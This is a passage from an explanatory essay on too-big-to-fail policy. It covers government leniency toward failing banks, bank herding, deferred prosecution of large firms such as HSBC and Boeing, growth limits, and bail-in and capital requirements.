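Interest rates fell in 1983, and many traditional thrifts recovered. But insolvent thrifts still held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and new laws had allowed thrifts to make much riskier loans. The industry grew by 56 percent in three years. Some thrifts bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, though loans to property developers probably caused most of the losses. The final cost was about $160 billion.

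Some of that cost came from thrifts that had been sound in 1982, so the rise from $25 billion does not measure how much the delay cost. *Capital forbearance and thrifts* makes a fairer comparison by following the 996 thrifts that already fell short of capital standards at the end of the 1970s. Closing them late cost significantly more than closing them promptly would have.

Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy*, compared states where regulators left many undercapitalized institutions open with states where they left few. To separate the effects of leniency from its causes, he used the fact that only 19 states had chartered savings banks by the early 1900s. The FDIC later insured these thrifts. It had more than 3,500 employees in 1980, while the fund that insured other thrifts had 34. States with savings banks therefore tended to see less leniency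 in the 1980s, for reasons unrelated to their economies at the time.

Leniency brought a property boom and then a deeper bust, in which state output fell by more than 3 percent on average. Healthier banks located near weak banks with lenient regulators also moved into high-risk lending. The herding models predict this, but competition could also have caused it. Insolvent thrifts were bidding up deposit rates, and sound banks that had to match those rates needed loans that paid more.

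### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

In March 2023 the American government protected every depositor at two banks that regulators had not treated as systemically important. Silicon Valley Bank was the country's 16th largest and served mainly technology companies, many of which had deposits far above the $250,000 insurance limit. It had bought long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, just as the thrifts' mortgages had. Customers withdrew $42 billion by the end of Thursday, March 9, according to My Central Oregon's *Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, and the bank failed the next day. New York's banking regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion in assets, that Sunday.

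The same day, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money back. They relied on a "systemic risk exception" to the rule that the FDIC must close banks in the cheapest way. The Fed also offered other banks loans and accepted their bonds as collateral at face value, although the market price was lower.

Officials feared for other banks with bonds and nervous depositors like Silicon Valley Bank's. They might have let that bank's large depositors take losses if it had been the only one with these problems. The Fed's loans resemble the help in Farhi and Tirole's model because they were most valuable to banks whose bonds had lost the most.

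But the shareholders of the two failed banks lost their investment, and the senior managers lost their jobs. In the two-bank example, a rescue on these terms would be worth nothing to shareholders, so they would have no reason to herd. Still, large depositors learned that they might be safe in a medium-sized bank if enough others shared its weaknesses.

### Other reasons to follow the herd

Firms also take the same risks even when nobody expects a rescue. Banks that use the same credit ratings or risk models tend to find the same loans attractive, and institutions that rely on the same AI model may also make similar choices. Investors often judge fund managers against a market benchmark, so a manager who holds something different risks falling behind it. Reputation has a similar effect inside a bank. A lending chief who loses money on property can blame the market if every competitor did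 too, but she may be fired for losing it on an unusual bet.

A single remark can fit several of these explanations. In the summer of 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, said that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance." Farhi and Tirole quote him to illustrate their theory, but he could equally have been describing a fear of losing business to competitors.

To separate these causes, researchers need a change in the chance of a rescue that leaves models, benchmarks and careers as they were. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* uses the 1989 closure of the thrifts' insurance fund as such a change. The fund had often kept failed thrifts open, but the agency that replaced it could at first only close or sell them, so shareholders now stood to lose everything if their thrift failed. Other thrifts belonged to their depositors, whom deposit insurance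 covered both before and after the change.

After the change, thrifts with shareholders moved toward safe securities and away from loans on apartment buildings, compared with depositor-owned thrifts. Sharma estimates that the change led them to hold $4.5 billion more in securities. Both groups were in the same industry and faced the same new regulations, so an industry-wide trend probably doesn't explain the difference. But the study measures how much risk thrifts took, and a thrift can take less risk without becoming less like its neighbors.

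A direct test would measure whether banks' loans become more alike when governments become more likely to rescue banks that fail together. If rescues are the cause, the change should be greatest among banks that could not afford to buy a failed competitor. Herding caused by reputation or benchmarks would not show this pattern. The case that governments are gentler when many banks fail is much stronger than the case that banks herd to take advantage of that leniency.

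### Making it pay to be different

One remedy is to charge banks for resembling each other. In the two-bank example with *G* at 6, herding earns each bank an extra 0.64, so a charge on shared risks of more than 0.64 would end it. But resemblance is hard to measure. Two banks may lend to different industries and still depend on the same source of short-term funding, and a supervisor can discover this only by comparing all the banks at once.

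Farhi and Tirole prefer a rule requiring every bank to hold enough cash, or sufficiently limit its short-term debt, to survive a crisis at normal interest rates. The central bank would then gain nothing by cutting rates, and banks would know it. If enforcement is expensive, they would apply the rule first to the banks that the government would be most tempted to save. Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, since the government would be as tempted to rescue twenty small banks as two large ones with the same total debts. They also warn that banks will try to satisfy such a rule with assets that only look safe, and that each bank has more reason to do this when others do.

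A government can also change the terms of a rescue. If it takes 60 percent of the shares in any bank it saves, the rescue is worth 4 to existing shareholders instead of 10, and herding is profitable only if *G* is below 4. But Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners with too small a stake may stop caring whether the bank makes good loans, and it could then be worth less than if the government had liquidated it.

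They propose lending public money to the surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones. If this raises *G* from 6 to 12, each bank prefers to take different risks from the others. In their model the loans cost the public no more than a rescue would, so the government has no reason to break its promise when the crisis comes.

This only works if some banks survive. For crises in which every bank needs help, *Let the Worst One Fail* suggests that the government support the banks that have performed best and close the worst or merge them into others. Even if the government cannot avoid putting public money into the banking system, it can still choose who receives it, which gives each bank a reason to do better than its competitors.

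Rewarding survivors can worsen the too-big-to-fail problem. When the Fed financed JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns in 2008, it helped a healthy bank buy a failing one, much as Acharya and Yorulmazer recommend. The purchase also made one of the country's largest banks larger, and so harder to close if it got into trouble.

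## Why prosecutors avoid convicting systemically important firms

A bank that grows by buying its failed competitors also becomes harder to prosecute. Courts cannot imprison a company, so the sentence is usually a fine and probation. Prosecutors worry more about how regulators, customers and lenders will react to the conviction.

### What follows a conviction

A conviction can disqualify a company from federal contracts and grants, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2016) explained. Agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Health and Human Services can also refuse to do business with it, often after a hearing that requires relatively little proof. For a drugmaker that sells heavily to public health programs, losing that business could be worse than any fine. A bank may lose its charter, which it needs to operate. Customers who doubt that the company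 will survive may leave before any agency acts.

American law makes large companies easy to convict. A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if company policy forbade it. Much therefore depends on which companies prosecutors choose to charge.

The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* lists eleven factors for prosecutors to consider, including the seriousness of the crime, the company's record and its cooperation. Another is "collateral consequences", which covers disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders, employees and others who were not at fault, as well as the effect on the public. Eric Holder included it in the first version of the rules in 1999, when he was deputy attorney general.

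The rules create no presumption for or against charging a company, and a serious enough crime can justify prosecution regardless of the other factors. But they don't specify how much harm a prosecution would have to cause before a prosecutor should decline to charge, so two prosecutors could follow them faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same bank.

### Arthur Andersen

Defense lawyers who warn that a charge will destroy a company usually cite Arthur Andersen. As the SEC began investigating Enron in 2001, people at Andersen urged employees to destroy Enron records. Prosecutors asked the firm to plead guilty, and when it refused they offered to defer the prosecution, which would have spared it a conviction. Andersen declined before and after its indictment in March 2002 because it wanted the government to clear it of wrongdoing. This is the account of Samuel Buell, who worked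 on the prosecution, as summarized in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) reports that the firm also ran an aggressive publicity campaign and that its workers protested at the courthouse.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice that June. The firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which effectively closed it, and about 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. The fine was only $500,000. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had collapsed.

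Arthur Andersen's collapse had causes besides the prosecution. Clients had started leaving months before the indictment, and the firm had been involved in scandals other than Enron. Auditors are also unusually fragile, because clients pay largely for the credibility of the firm's signature, and partners who move to a competitor can take clients with them. A conviction that would ruin an auditor might do little harm to an oil company. Buell does not think the case shows that prosecutors should avoid indicting firms.

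### Do other convicted companies collapse?

In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) was the first to check systematically what happened to convicted companies. Using a database compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett, he found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from an early draft in which Markoff had found 51 convicted public companies. Thirty-six were still trading on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged or accepted a takeover on favorable terms. Four had failed, but for reasons Markoff judged unrelated to their convictions.

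These results are weaker evidence about giant banks than about ordinary companies. Prosecutors probably offered gentler settlements to the companies that a conviction was most likely to destroy, instead of convicting them. The sample is also small. Even if each conviction had a 5 percent chance of destroying the company, there would be a 7 percent chance that none of the 51 did. A 5 percent risk is tolerable if the company's collapse would cost bystanders $1 billion, but if it would cost them $1 trillion, the expected harm is $50 billion, far more than the $18 billion that deterrence was worth in the earlier example.

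Markoff accepts that a conviction would put some companies in real danger. He wants prosecutors to reserve deferred prosecution for cases where a conviction would threaten a company's core business. Most large companies would then face conviction, but a bank that might lose its charter could still avoid it.

### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

In 2003 Larry Thompson, then deputy attorney general, encouraged prosecutors to settle with companies through *deferred prosecution agreements* (DPAs), according to *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley 2023). The Justice Department had used DPAs with a few companies in the 1990s, but they then became a common way of dealing with large ones.

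Prosecutors and the company negotiate in private. Once they agree, prosecutors file a criminal charge in court together with the agreement. The company signs a statement of facts describing the crime, accepts responsibility for it and promises not to contradict the statement.

The company then pays a fine, gives up money it made from the crime and sometimes compensates victims. It also promises reforms, such as appointing a compliance director or changing its board. Prosecutors may require it to hire an independent monitor, who examines the company from inside and reports on whether it obeys the law.

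The agreement runs for a fixed term, often three years, while the charge remains pending. If prosecutors decide the company has broken its promises, they can take it to trial and use the signed statement as evidence. Otherwise, they ask the judge to dismiss the charge when the term ends, and the company is never convicted. Judges have little say before then, because appeals courts have held that they cannot rewrite or supervise these agreements.

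A *non-prosecution agreement* (NPA) contains similar promises, but prosecutors normally file no charge, so no judge is involved. A guilty plea produces a conviction, and the judge can reject the plea. Shirley notes that companies that plead guilty are less likely to have a monitor, and prosecutors usually have no further contact with them. But a plea can legally include reforms, and Markoff found that many pleas did require compliance programs.

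A DPA avoids the harm of a conviction only by postponing the threat of one. Suppose prosecutors sign a DPA because a conviction would cost bystanders $30 billion. If the company breaks the agreement two years later, convicting it would still cost bystanders $30 billion. The signed confession makes the trial easier to win but doesn't reduce that harm. But prosecutors do have more to lose by backing down, since every other company with a DPA will notice.

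### HSBC

The fullest evidence of how the Justice Department made such a decision comes from a July 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, which the full committee did not officially adopt. The staff obtained internal Treasury emails about HSBC after three years of requests and a subpoena. The Justice Department handed over no records of its own deliberations, so the emails mostly show what officials at other agencies heard from prosecutors.

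HSBC's American bank had too few staff monitoring for money laundering. From at least 2006 to 2009, it put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion of wire transfers and $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the bank. Other parts of the group moved about $660 million for customers in countries under American sanctions, including Iran and Sudan, partly by removing names from payment messages. HSBC's head of compliance acknowledged in 2003 that altering messages could lead to a sanctions case against the group, but affiliates were allowed to continue for three more years.

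In August 2012 prosecutors proposed that HSBC pay $800 million for the money laundering and $375 million for the sanctions violations. They were in a hurry because New York's state banking regulator had just embarrassed the federal agencies by settling with another British bank, Standard Chartered, before they did. The Treasury's sanctions office was still waiting for HSBC to list its violations, and the office's acting chief counsel thought it "a little crazy" to be discussing amounts already.

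On September 4, Jennifer Shasky, who led the Justice Department's money laundering section, told the other agencies on a call that prosecutors were considering asking for a guilty plea. Her section had recommended one under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to guard against money laundering. The news alarmed officials from Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which was on the call. Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Bernanke at the Federal Reserve, with a copy to Treasury Secretary Geithner. He warned that prosecuting such an important bank could cause financial contagion, particularly in Europe and Asia, and suggested that American authorities were treating British banks more harshly than their own.

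The agencies spoke again on September 11. The Comptroller of the Currency's staff said that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter, and that they could not rule out a hearing. FSA officials called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even the threat of revocation "could result in a global financial disaster". Senior Justice Department officials were still seriously considering prosecution but wanted to understand the consequences first, so they asked the Treasury. David Cohen, a Treasury under secretary, later testified that the department replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment.

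Prosecutors stopped joining the weekly calls. On November 7, HSBC's executives came to Washington to argue against a guilty plea. Holder attended the meeting, and the department offered a "take-it-or-leave-it" DPA, to be announced within a week.

HSBC instead negotiated for another month and won changes. In the original draft, executives who failed a compliance review would lose their whole bonus. The final version covered only senior executives, who "could" lose the bonus if they failed. The draft also offered no protection from prosecution to anyone who knowingly handled payments for people under terrorism or weapons sanctions. The final agreement conditionally protected them for payments the bank had already disclosed.

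The settlement, announced on December 11, required HSBC to admit the violations, pay $1.92 billion and accept five years of deferred prosecution. An analyst quoted in Rolling Stone estimated the payment at about five weeks of the bank's income.

In the emails the staff quote, officials repeatedly warn of disaster, but nobody estimates its likelihood or cost. The worst outcome also depended on a decision by another American official, the Comptroller, who could have held the hearing and let HSBC keep its charter. A promise to do so, made before the plea, might have removed most of the danger the British described.

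Holder testified about the size of banks in March 2013, three months after this settlement. In May he retracted the testimony and promised to bring any case the department could prove. The Republican staff concluded that this retraction had misled Congress. HSBC had admitted the facts, so a lack of proof could not explain the decision. The emails make it hard to believe that economic harm was a minor consideration, but without the department's own records they cannot prove that it was the deciding one.

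### Guilty pleas without the usual consequences

In 2014 prosecutors began obtaining guilty pleas from large banks after finding out how regulators would respond. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May to helping Americans evade taxes and agreed to pay $2.6 billion. New York's regulator let the bank keep its license, and the SEC waived a rule that would have stopped it from managing American mutual funds.

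BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, agreed that summer to plead guilty to moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba and to pay nearly $9 billion. It kept its New York license, but the state regulator suspended some of its dollar clearing for a year, mainly in oil and gas finance. The suspension did not start until January 2015, which gave customers time to make other arrangements.

In May 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to rigging currency prices. Prosecutors also decided that the Swiss bank UBS had broken its 2012 non-prosecution agreement over interest-rate manipulation through its own currency trading, and made it plead guilty to that manipulation. The SEC again waived penalties that would have followed automatically, over the dissent of Commissioner Kara Stein.

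None of these convictions brought down a bank or caused a panic. Credit Suisse did collapse after a run in 2023, but that was nine years after its guilty plea. Prosecutors could therefore have convicted HSBC without doing unacceptable harm if regulators had cooperated in the same way.

Waivers reduce the punishment as well as the harm to bystanders. Suppose a conviction would cost a bank $20 billion in lost business and cost bystanders $30 billion. If waivers cut each figure to $1 billion, prosecutors can convict the bank with much less harm to bystanders, but other banks have little to fear beyond the fine. And if regulators grant waivers every time, banks will expect them, just as creditors expect a rescue.

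Alexander and Arlen (2018), in *Does Conviction Matter*, prefer deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) partly because a conviction can trigger an exclusion automatically, whereas a DPA leaves many agencies free to exclude a company only when it is still dangerous. According to Shirley, Alexander and Arlen also expect convictions and DPAs to do similar damage to a company's reputation, which depends more on the crime and the company's response than on which of the two is used. But an agency with that freedom must still be willing to exclude a company that the public needs.

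The 2014 conviction did not reform Credit Suisse. In May 2025 one of its units, by then owned by UBS, pleaded guilty to helping customers hide more than $4 billion from American tax authorities. The Justice Department said the bank had violated its 2014 plea agreement.

### Limits on growth

Regulators have also tried punishing banks by limiting their growth. Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from exceeding its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and controls. The limit lasted until June 2025. By comparison, JPMorgan's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to about $4 trillion at the end of 2024.

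A growth limit becomes more expensive the longer a bank takes to reform. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in assets, earns 1 percent a year on them, and would grow by 5 percent a year without the limit. The limit costs it $0.5 billion of profit in the first year and about $4.1 billion in the seventh, for a total of about $15.5 billion over the seven years. Shareholders lose less than this, because a bank that cannot grow needs less capital and can return some to them, but they still have a strong reason to press managers to fix the problem.

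Existing customers keep their accounts, and new ones can usually go to another bank. The harm to bystanders therefore builds slowly, and the regulator can adjust the limit if the harm becomes serious. During the pandemic in 2020, the Fed let Wells Fargo exclude emergency loans to small businesses from the total.

In October 2024 regulators and prosecutors combined a growth limit with a conviction. TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money after criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Comptroller of the Currency limited the group's two American banks to $434 billion in combined assets, and could make them shrink by up to 7 percent if they missed reform deadlines.

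Prosecutors charged the laundering under the general conspiracy law. A conviction under the money laundering law itself would have required the Comptroller to start proceedings to revoke the bank's charter. Nobody wanted to risk that penalty, so the bank received a limit on its growth instead.

Enforcers can clearly use such limits when competitors are able to grow instead, but limiting a company with few competitors does more harm to its customers. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused to let Boeing build more than 38 of the planes a month. It kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. Airlines could not easily turn to Airbus, the only other large manufacturer, because it had already sold years of production. But the limit did less harm than it seemed to, since Boeing was struggling to build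 38 a month anyway for much of that time. A limit also has little effect on a company that has no plans to grow, so it cannot replace conviction in every case.

### Boeing

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, because two employees had misled the FAA about changes to the plane's flight-control software. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) the same day. Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, but the agreement did not require an independent monitor.

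Boeing's three-year DPA was two days from its end when the panel blew out. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a program to prevent fraud (*United States v. The Boeing Company*). That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December because it gave the court too little say over the monitor and included a provision about diversity in choosing one, not because of any harm to the economy.

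O'Connor set a trial for June 2025, but prosecutors signed an NPA with Boeing in May. It required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including more than $445 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance and safety, according to SupplyChainBrain. Most of the rest was a fine. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. Because the 2021 charge was still pending, prosecutors had to ask O'Connor to dismiss it.

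Judge O'Connor reluctantly granted the dismissal in November. *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the families' lawyer, quotes much of the order. Prosecutors had cited the risk of losing at trial, which O'Connor called "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He agreed with the families that the NPA "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but held that he could not refuse a dismissal merely because he thought it was against the public interest. The government said that relatives of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the NPA, according to Fortune (2025).

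The families who objected appealed and lost on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the dispute over the 2021 DPA was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from that agreement. It also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the NPA, and that victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether the dismissal served the public. The same court had dismissed an earlier challenge as premature in 2023, which the families' lawyer called a bait-and-switch in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

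It is not clear that prosecutors spared Boeing because it was too important to convict. The government depends on Boeing, and in March 2025, with the trial approaching, chose it to build the Air Force's next fighter. But prosecutors had been willing to convict Boeing in 2024, when it was just as important. A new administration had taken office since then, and in May 2025 the Criminal Division told prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly. Whatever the reason, Boeing broke a DPA and ended up with milder terms than the plea it had accepted a year earlier. Other companies with DPAs now have less reason to fear breaching them.

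### Do the agreements change companies?

In his 2014 book, also called *Too Big to Jail*, Garrett counted 255 DPAs and NPAs with companies between 2001 and 2012. Prosecutors convicted more than 2,000 companies in the same years, but most were small, while the agreements went disproportionately to large public companies. Only about a quarter of the agreements required a monitor.

Garrett's later work drew attention to companies that settled repeatedly. JPMorgan, for example, signed DPAs in 2014 and 2020 and pleaded guilty in between. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before.

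A firm's second settlement may cover misconduct from before its first. HSBC signed a new DPA in January 2018, a month after its first one ended, over employees who had traded ahead of clients' currency orders. Those trades took place in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement. Very large companies will also have more repeat cases simply because they employ more people who might break the law.

Shirley made a more careful comparison of American public companies that settled criminal cases between 2003 and 2018, examining how their misconduct changed after they signed an agreement or pleaded guilty. Companies with agreements became less likely to face another criminal case or an SEC action over their accounts. She found no similar improvement after guilty pleas. But companies with agreements were more likely than those that pleaded guilty to violate federal, state and local regulations afterward.

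The fall in criminal cases is hard to interpret, because prosecutors who were reluctant to convict a company once may be reluctant to charge it again. The fall in SEC actions is better evidence of real improvement, because a different agency brings them. But prosecutors do not assign settlements at random. A company that gets a deferred prosecution agreement may already have replaced its managers or cooperated more fully, and might have behaved better anyway.

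Supporters of DPAs argue that these agreements can reform a company in ways that a trial cannot. A trial ends in an acquittal or a sentence, while a DPA lets prosecutors require specific changes and check for years whether the company makes them. This is a good argument against relying on trials, but trials of large companies are rare. Breuer claimed in 2012 that in many ways DPAs punish, deter and rehabilitate as well as guilty pleas do. Compared with a guilty plea that includes the same reforms and monitor, a DPA's main advantage is that it avoids the consequences of a conviction.

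The monitor may matter more than the form of the settlement. Gallo and colleagues, whom Shirley cites, found that companies violated fewer regulations while they had a monitor and more once the probationary period ended.

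## Making failure affordable: capital, resolution and bail-in

Even with a law against rescues, governments would still want to rescue big banks, because a failure would do just as much harm. After 2008 the large economies tried instead to reduce that harm in advance, so that a future treasury could let a big bank fail. In the earlier example, this would mean cutting the cost to bystanders from $30 billion to less than the $18 billion that deterrence was worth. Prosecutors would also have less reason to fear that a conviction might bring down the financial system.

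The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, assessed these reforms in its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020).

### The four main tools

*Capital surcharges* work before a bank gets into trouble. A bank's capital is mainly its equity, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, who absorb losses before anyone else. Regulators make the most important banks fund more of their assets with equity. This makes failure less likely, though it does little to limit the damage if a bank fails. The surcharge also gives banks a reason to become smaller or simpler, because a lower score for systemic importance brings a lower surcharge.

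American regulators calculate the surcharge in two ways and apply the higher result, as the Federal Reserve's *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025) explains. One method uses the five Basel categories. The other, which usually gives the higher figure, replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding. The American surcharge therefore usually reflects how vulnerable a bank is to a run, but not how hard the bank would be to replace.

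*Loss-absorbing debt* is used once the bank has failed. The largest banks must issue bonds that the authorities can write down or convert into shares, and investors know this when they buy them. International rules set a minimum for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which is the sum of this debt and the bank's capital. TLAC should be large enough to cover the losses and give the bank new capital.

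American banking groups issue these bonds from a holding company, the parent that owns the banks and brokerages. In *Dangerous Defects in Resolution Planning for Global Systemically Important Banks*, Mayer describes the intended procedure, called "single point of entry", in which the parent absorbs its subsidiaries' losses and is the only company to enter resolution, while the subsidiaries stay open.

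*Living wills* are plans that banks write while they are healthy. A recovery plan describes how a bank would save itself, for example by selling a business. A resolution plan describes how to wind it down without disrupting the financial system. Writing these plans may reveal that one subsidiary runs the computers all the others depend on, while there is still time to change that.

*Resolution authority* is the legal power to take over a failing bank, overrule its shareholders and impose losses while its services continue. Congress preferred that large American financial groups go through ordinary bankruptcy, but it also let the FDIC take control as a fallback. To use this fallback, the Treasury Secretary must consult the president and have the support of two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's. These requirements make it harder to use the fallback instead of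 a rescue.

### A bail-in, step by step

A *bail-in* covers a bank's losses by writing down its debt or converting it into shares. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 loses 10 on bad loans. If this loss pushes its capital too low, its contingent convertible bonds lose their value or turn into shares.

| | Before the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 |
| Old shareholders' equity | 5 | 0 |
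| Contingent convertible bonds | 2 | 0 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 0 |
| New equity, owned by former bondholders | 0 | 9 |
| Deposits and other debt | 81 | 81 |

The resolution authority takes control, ideally on a Friday evening, and estimates the loss. The loss wipes out the shareholders' 5 first, then the 2 of convertibles, then 3 of the bail-in bonds. The authority turns the other 9 of bonds into shares, so the bondholders now own the bank. On Monday it reopens with equity equal to 10 percent of its assets, twice the earlier ratio, and depositors have lost nothing. Without the bail-in, the bank would owe 95 against assets of 90, and a government that wanted to protect every creditor would have to put in at least 5.

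The bank can lose up to 19 before depositors lose anything, but a bail-in would fail well before that. After a loss of 17, the bank would reopen with only 2 of equity, and depositors would probably run. To reopen with equity of 5 percent, it can lose no more than about 14.7. The authority therefore needs a good estimate of the loss within a weekend, and the FSB listed asset valuation among the remaining obstacles to resolution.

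### Why a government might not go through with it

A bail-in moves losses from taxpayers to bondholders, whom the government may also want to protect. Suppose a second bank with the same balance sheet had bought 8 of the 12 in bail-in bonds. It would immediately lose 2 of its 5 in equity, and the other 6 it had put into the bonds would now be shares in a bank that had just failed. The FSB found that authorities lacked information on who owned the largest banks' loss-absorbing debt. Without that information, they would have to guess at the collateral harm of a bail-in, much as officials had to guess at the harm of Lehman's failure in 2008.

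The bondholders may also be voters. In November 2015, Italy's rescue of four small banks wiped out junior bonds that the banks had sold to thousands of their customers. A pensioner who had lost his savings killed himself, and the government later compensated many of the other bondholders. After that, Italian ministers had good reason to avoid another bail-in.

The average global systemically important bank has more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions, according to the FSB. If a foreign regulator fears that the parent will keep its money at home, it may seize the local subsidiary first and wreck the resolution plan for the whole group. To reassure foreign regulators, international rules require the parent to commit loss-absorbing resources to its important foreign operations in advance.

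A bail-in also leaves a bank exposed to a fast run, because it provides new capital but no new cash, and depositors who have lost nothing may still withdraw their money. *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors* raised this problem in a review of the living wills that eight large American banks had submitted in 2021. Chopra called the idea that such banks could go through an orderly bankruptcy "a fairy tale". One of them had more than $650 billion of uninsured liabilities that creditors could withdraw in a run, while the largest private loan ever made to keep a bankrupt company operating was just under $12 billion.

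A central bank could lend the missing cash. Such a loan is easier to justify after a bail-in, because the borrower is then solvent, but the public would still bear the risk that the authority had underestimated the losses. Chopra added that a large firm does much of its damage while it is spiraling toward failure, before any procedure begins.

### Italy in 2017

The European Union's resolution rules were new when two banks in northeastern Italy, Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, ran out of capital. On June 23, 2017, the European Central Bank declared both failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for resolving the euro area's most important banks, left both to Italian insolvency law. According to the SRB's *Notice summarising the effects of the decision taken* (2017), Veneto Banca met the first two legal conditions for resolution but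 not the third, that resolution be necessary in the public interest. The board reached the same conclusion about Banca Popolare di Vicenza.

Two days later the European Commission approved Italian state aid for the liquidation. The government would provide about €4.785 billion in cash and guarantees of up to about €12 billion so that Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, would take over the good parts of both businesses. The European Commission (2017) explained that EU rules outside the resolution framework let a country use its own money to soften the regional economic effects of a liquidation. Italy could therefore justify public aid by the banks' regional importance, even though they were not important enough for the European resolution procedure.

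Shareholders and junior bondholders lost their investments, but the aid protected senior creditors, which the Greens in the European Parliament objected to in *Circumvention of EU Law sets a dangerous precedent*. The Commission had a reasonable legal defense, since both banks left the market and the rules allowed the aid. But anyone lending to a medium-sized bank could now hope that its failure would be handled under a national procedure, with taxpayers covering losses that a bail-in would have imposed on lenders.

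Italy also put €5.4 billion into a larger bank, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, that summer, under an exception for banks that supervisors consider solvent. By contrast, when Spain's Banco Popular failed earlier in June, the Single Resolution Board wiped out its shareholders and junior bondholders and sold it to Santander for one euro, without public money. Popular was bigger than the two Venetian banks combined, so size does not explain the difference. Santander was willing to take the whole bank, while Intesa wanted only the good parts of the Venetian banks, with the state covering its risks.

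### More equity instead

In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig proposed that banks fund 20 to 30 percent of their total assets with equity. This would largely avoid the credibility problem. If the bank in the example had 19 of equity instead of 5 of equity and 14 of special bonds, a loss of 10 would leave it with 9 of equity, as the bail-in did. But shareholders would absorb the loss automatically, and no official would have to decide over a weekend whether to impose it.

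More equity also limits the damage a bank does while it is still open. Suppose a bank with 5 of equity and 100 of assets loses 1. To restore its 5 percent equity ratio without issuing shares, it must sell 19 of its remaining 99 of assets. A bank that started with 25 of equity and kept a 25 percent ratio would have to sell only 3. When many banks sell at once, prices fall and others lose money too. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticized the FSB's 2020 report for overlooking this benefit and treating equity mainly as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage risk-taking.

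Banks object that equity is expensive. If shareholders want a return of 10 percent and lenders want 3, a bank with 5 percent equity pays 3.35 percent for its funding on average. At 25 percent equity and the same rates, it would pay 4.75 percent and pass much of the increase on to borrowers.

Admati and Hellwig reply that the rates would change. The bank's loans are no riskier than before, and five times as much equity now shares the risk. If each share carries a fifth of the risk, shareholders should accept a fifth of the extra return, or 1.4 points above the lenders' 3 percent. The average cost is then 3.35 percent again. The bank loses some tax relief, because interest is usually deductible and dividends are not. With a 25 percent tax rate, replacing 20 of debt with equity costs it about 0.15 a year. It also loses some of the benefit of any implicit guarantee. Taxpayers gain what the bank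 loses in both cases.

The calculation assumes that shareholders fully price in the lower risk, but they may do so slowly or only in part. Banks could also meet a higher ratio by cutting loans rather than selling shares, and some lending might move to firms outside the banking rules. These are good reasons to phase in a higher requirement over several years, but weaker reasons to keep equity near 5 percent permanently, especially since the FSB found that the more modest increases after 2008 did not materially reduce the supply of credit.

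### Smaller banks

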